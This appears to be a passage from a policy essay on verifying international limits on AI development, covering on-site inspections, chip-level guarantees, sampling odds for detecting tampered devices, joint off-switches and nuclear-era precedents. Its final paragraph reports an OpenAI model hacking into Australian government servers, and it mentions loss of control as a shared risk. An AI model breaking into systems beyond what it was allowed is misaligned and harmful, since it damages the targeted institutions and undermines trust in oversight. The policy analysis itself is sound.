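Verified limits on AI development would address Powell's problem more directly. If the leader could not leap ahead undetected, its rival could safely wait. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. They suggest that, to protect secrets, AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let more than one state halt a dangerous project.

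An agreement would be of little use if the leader could expel the inspectors and complete a decisive system before anyone responded. If the leader needed three months to do this and its rival needed six months to react, the rival would gain little from seeing the leader break the agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal addressed this problem by keeping Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI, where a better method might shorten the time without any new equipment.

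*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how AI chips could support an agreement. Each chip would carry a second processor that could confirm how the chip had been used or block uses the agreement prohibited. States that distrusted one another could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would need to oversee chip factories, track shipments and register older chips that lacked the device. China now makes its own AI chips, so the system could not work without its consent.

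Inspectors would catch large-scale cheating more easily than small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie consider testing one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one, but if someone had tampered with ten, the chance would be only 1 percent. Ten devices are far too few to train a leading model, but tampering with even one might be enough to smuggle a finished model out of the system.

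In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are doubtful about limits on AI itself. They argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into both, exposing secrets a rival could exploit. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones. That could make some weapons easier to limit, but it would not address a rival's main fear, that a civilian model might become capable enough to design decisive weapons.

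Shared control of computing power would go further, but an earlier attempt to share control of nuclear technology shows how difficult this would be. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first, and the plan failed. A leader in AI would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. It would also have to trust its partners not to use a joint off-switch to win a quarrel over trade or Taiwan.

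Shared dangers may persuade governments to cooperate even when fear of one another does not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In September 2026, on the second day of President Xi's state visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), called the visit an opportunity for the two powers to agree on guard rails. Both governments have reason to prevent such incidents, so they may accept safety inspections before they accept limits on their power. But inspectors would also learn how far ahead the leader was, which would reassure a rival if the lead was small but give it a stronger reason to act if the lead was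 large.
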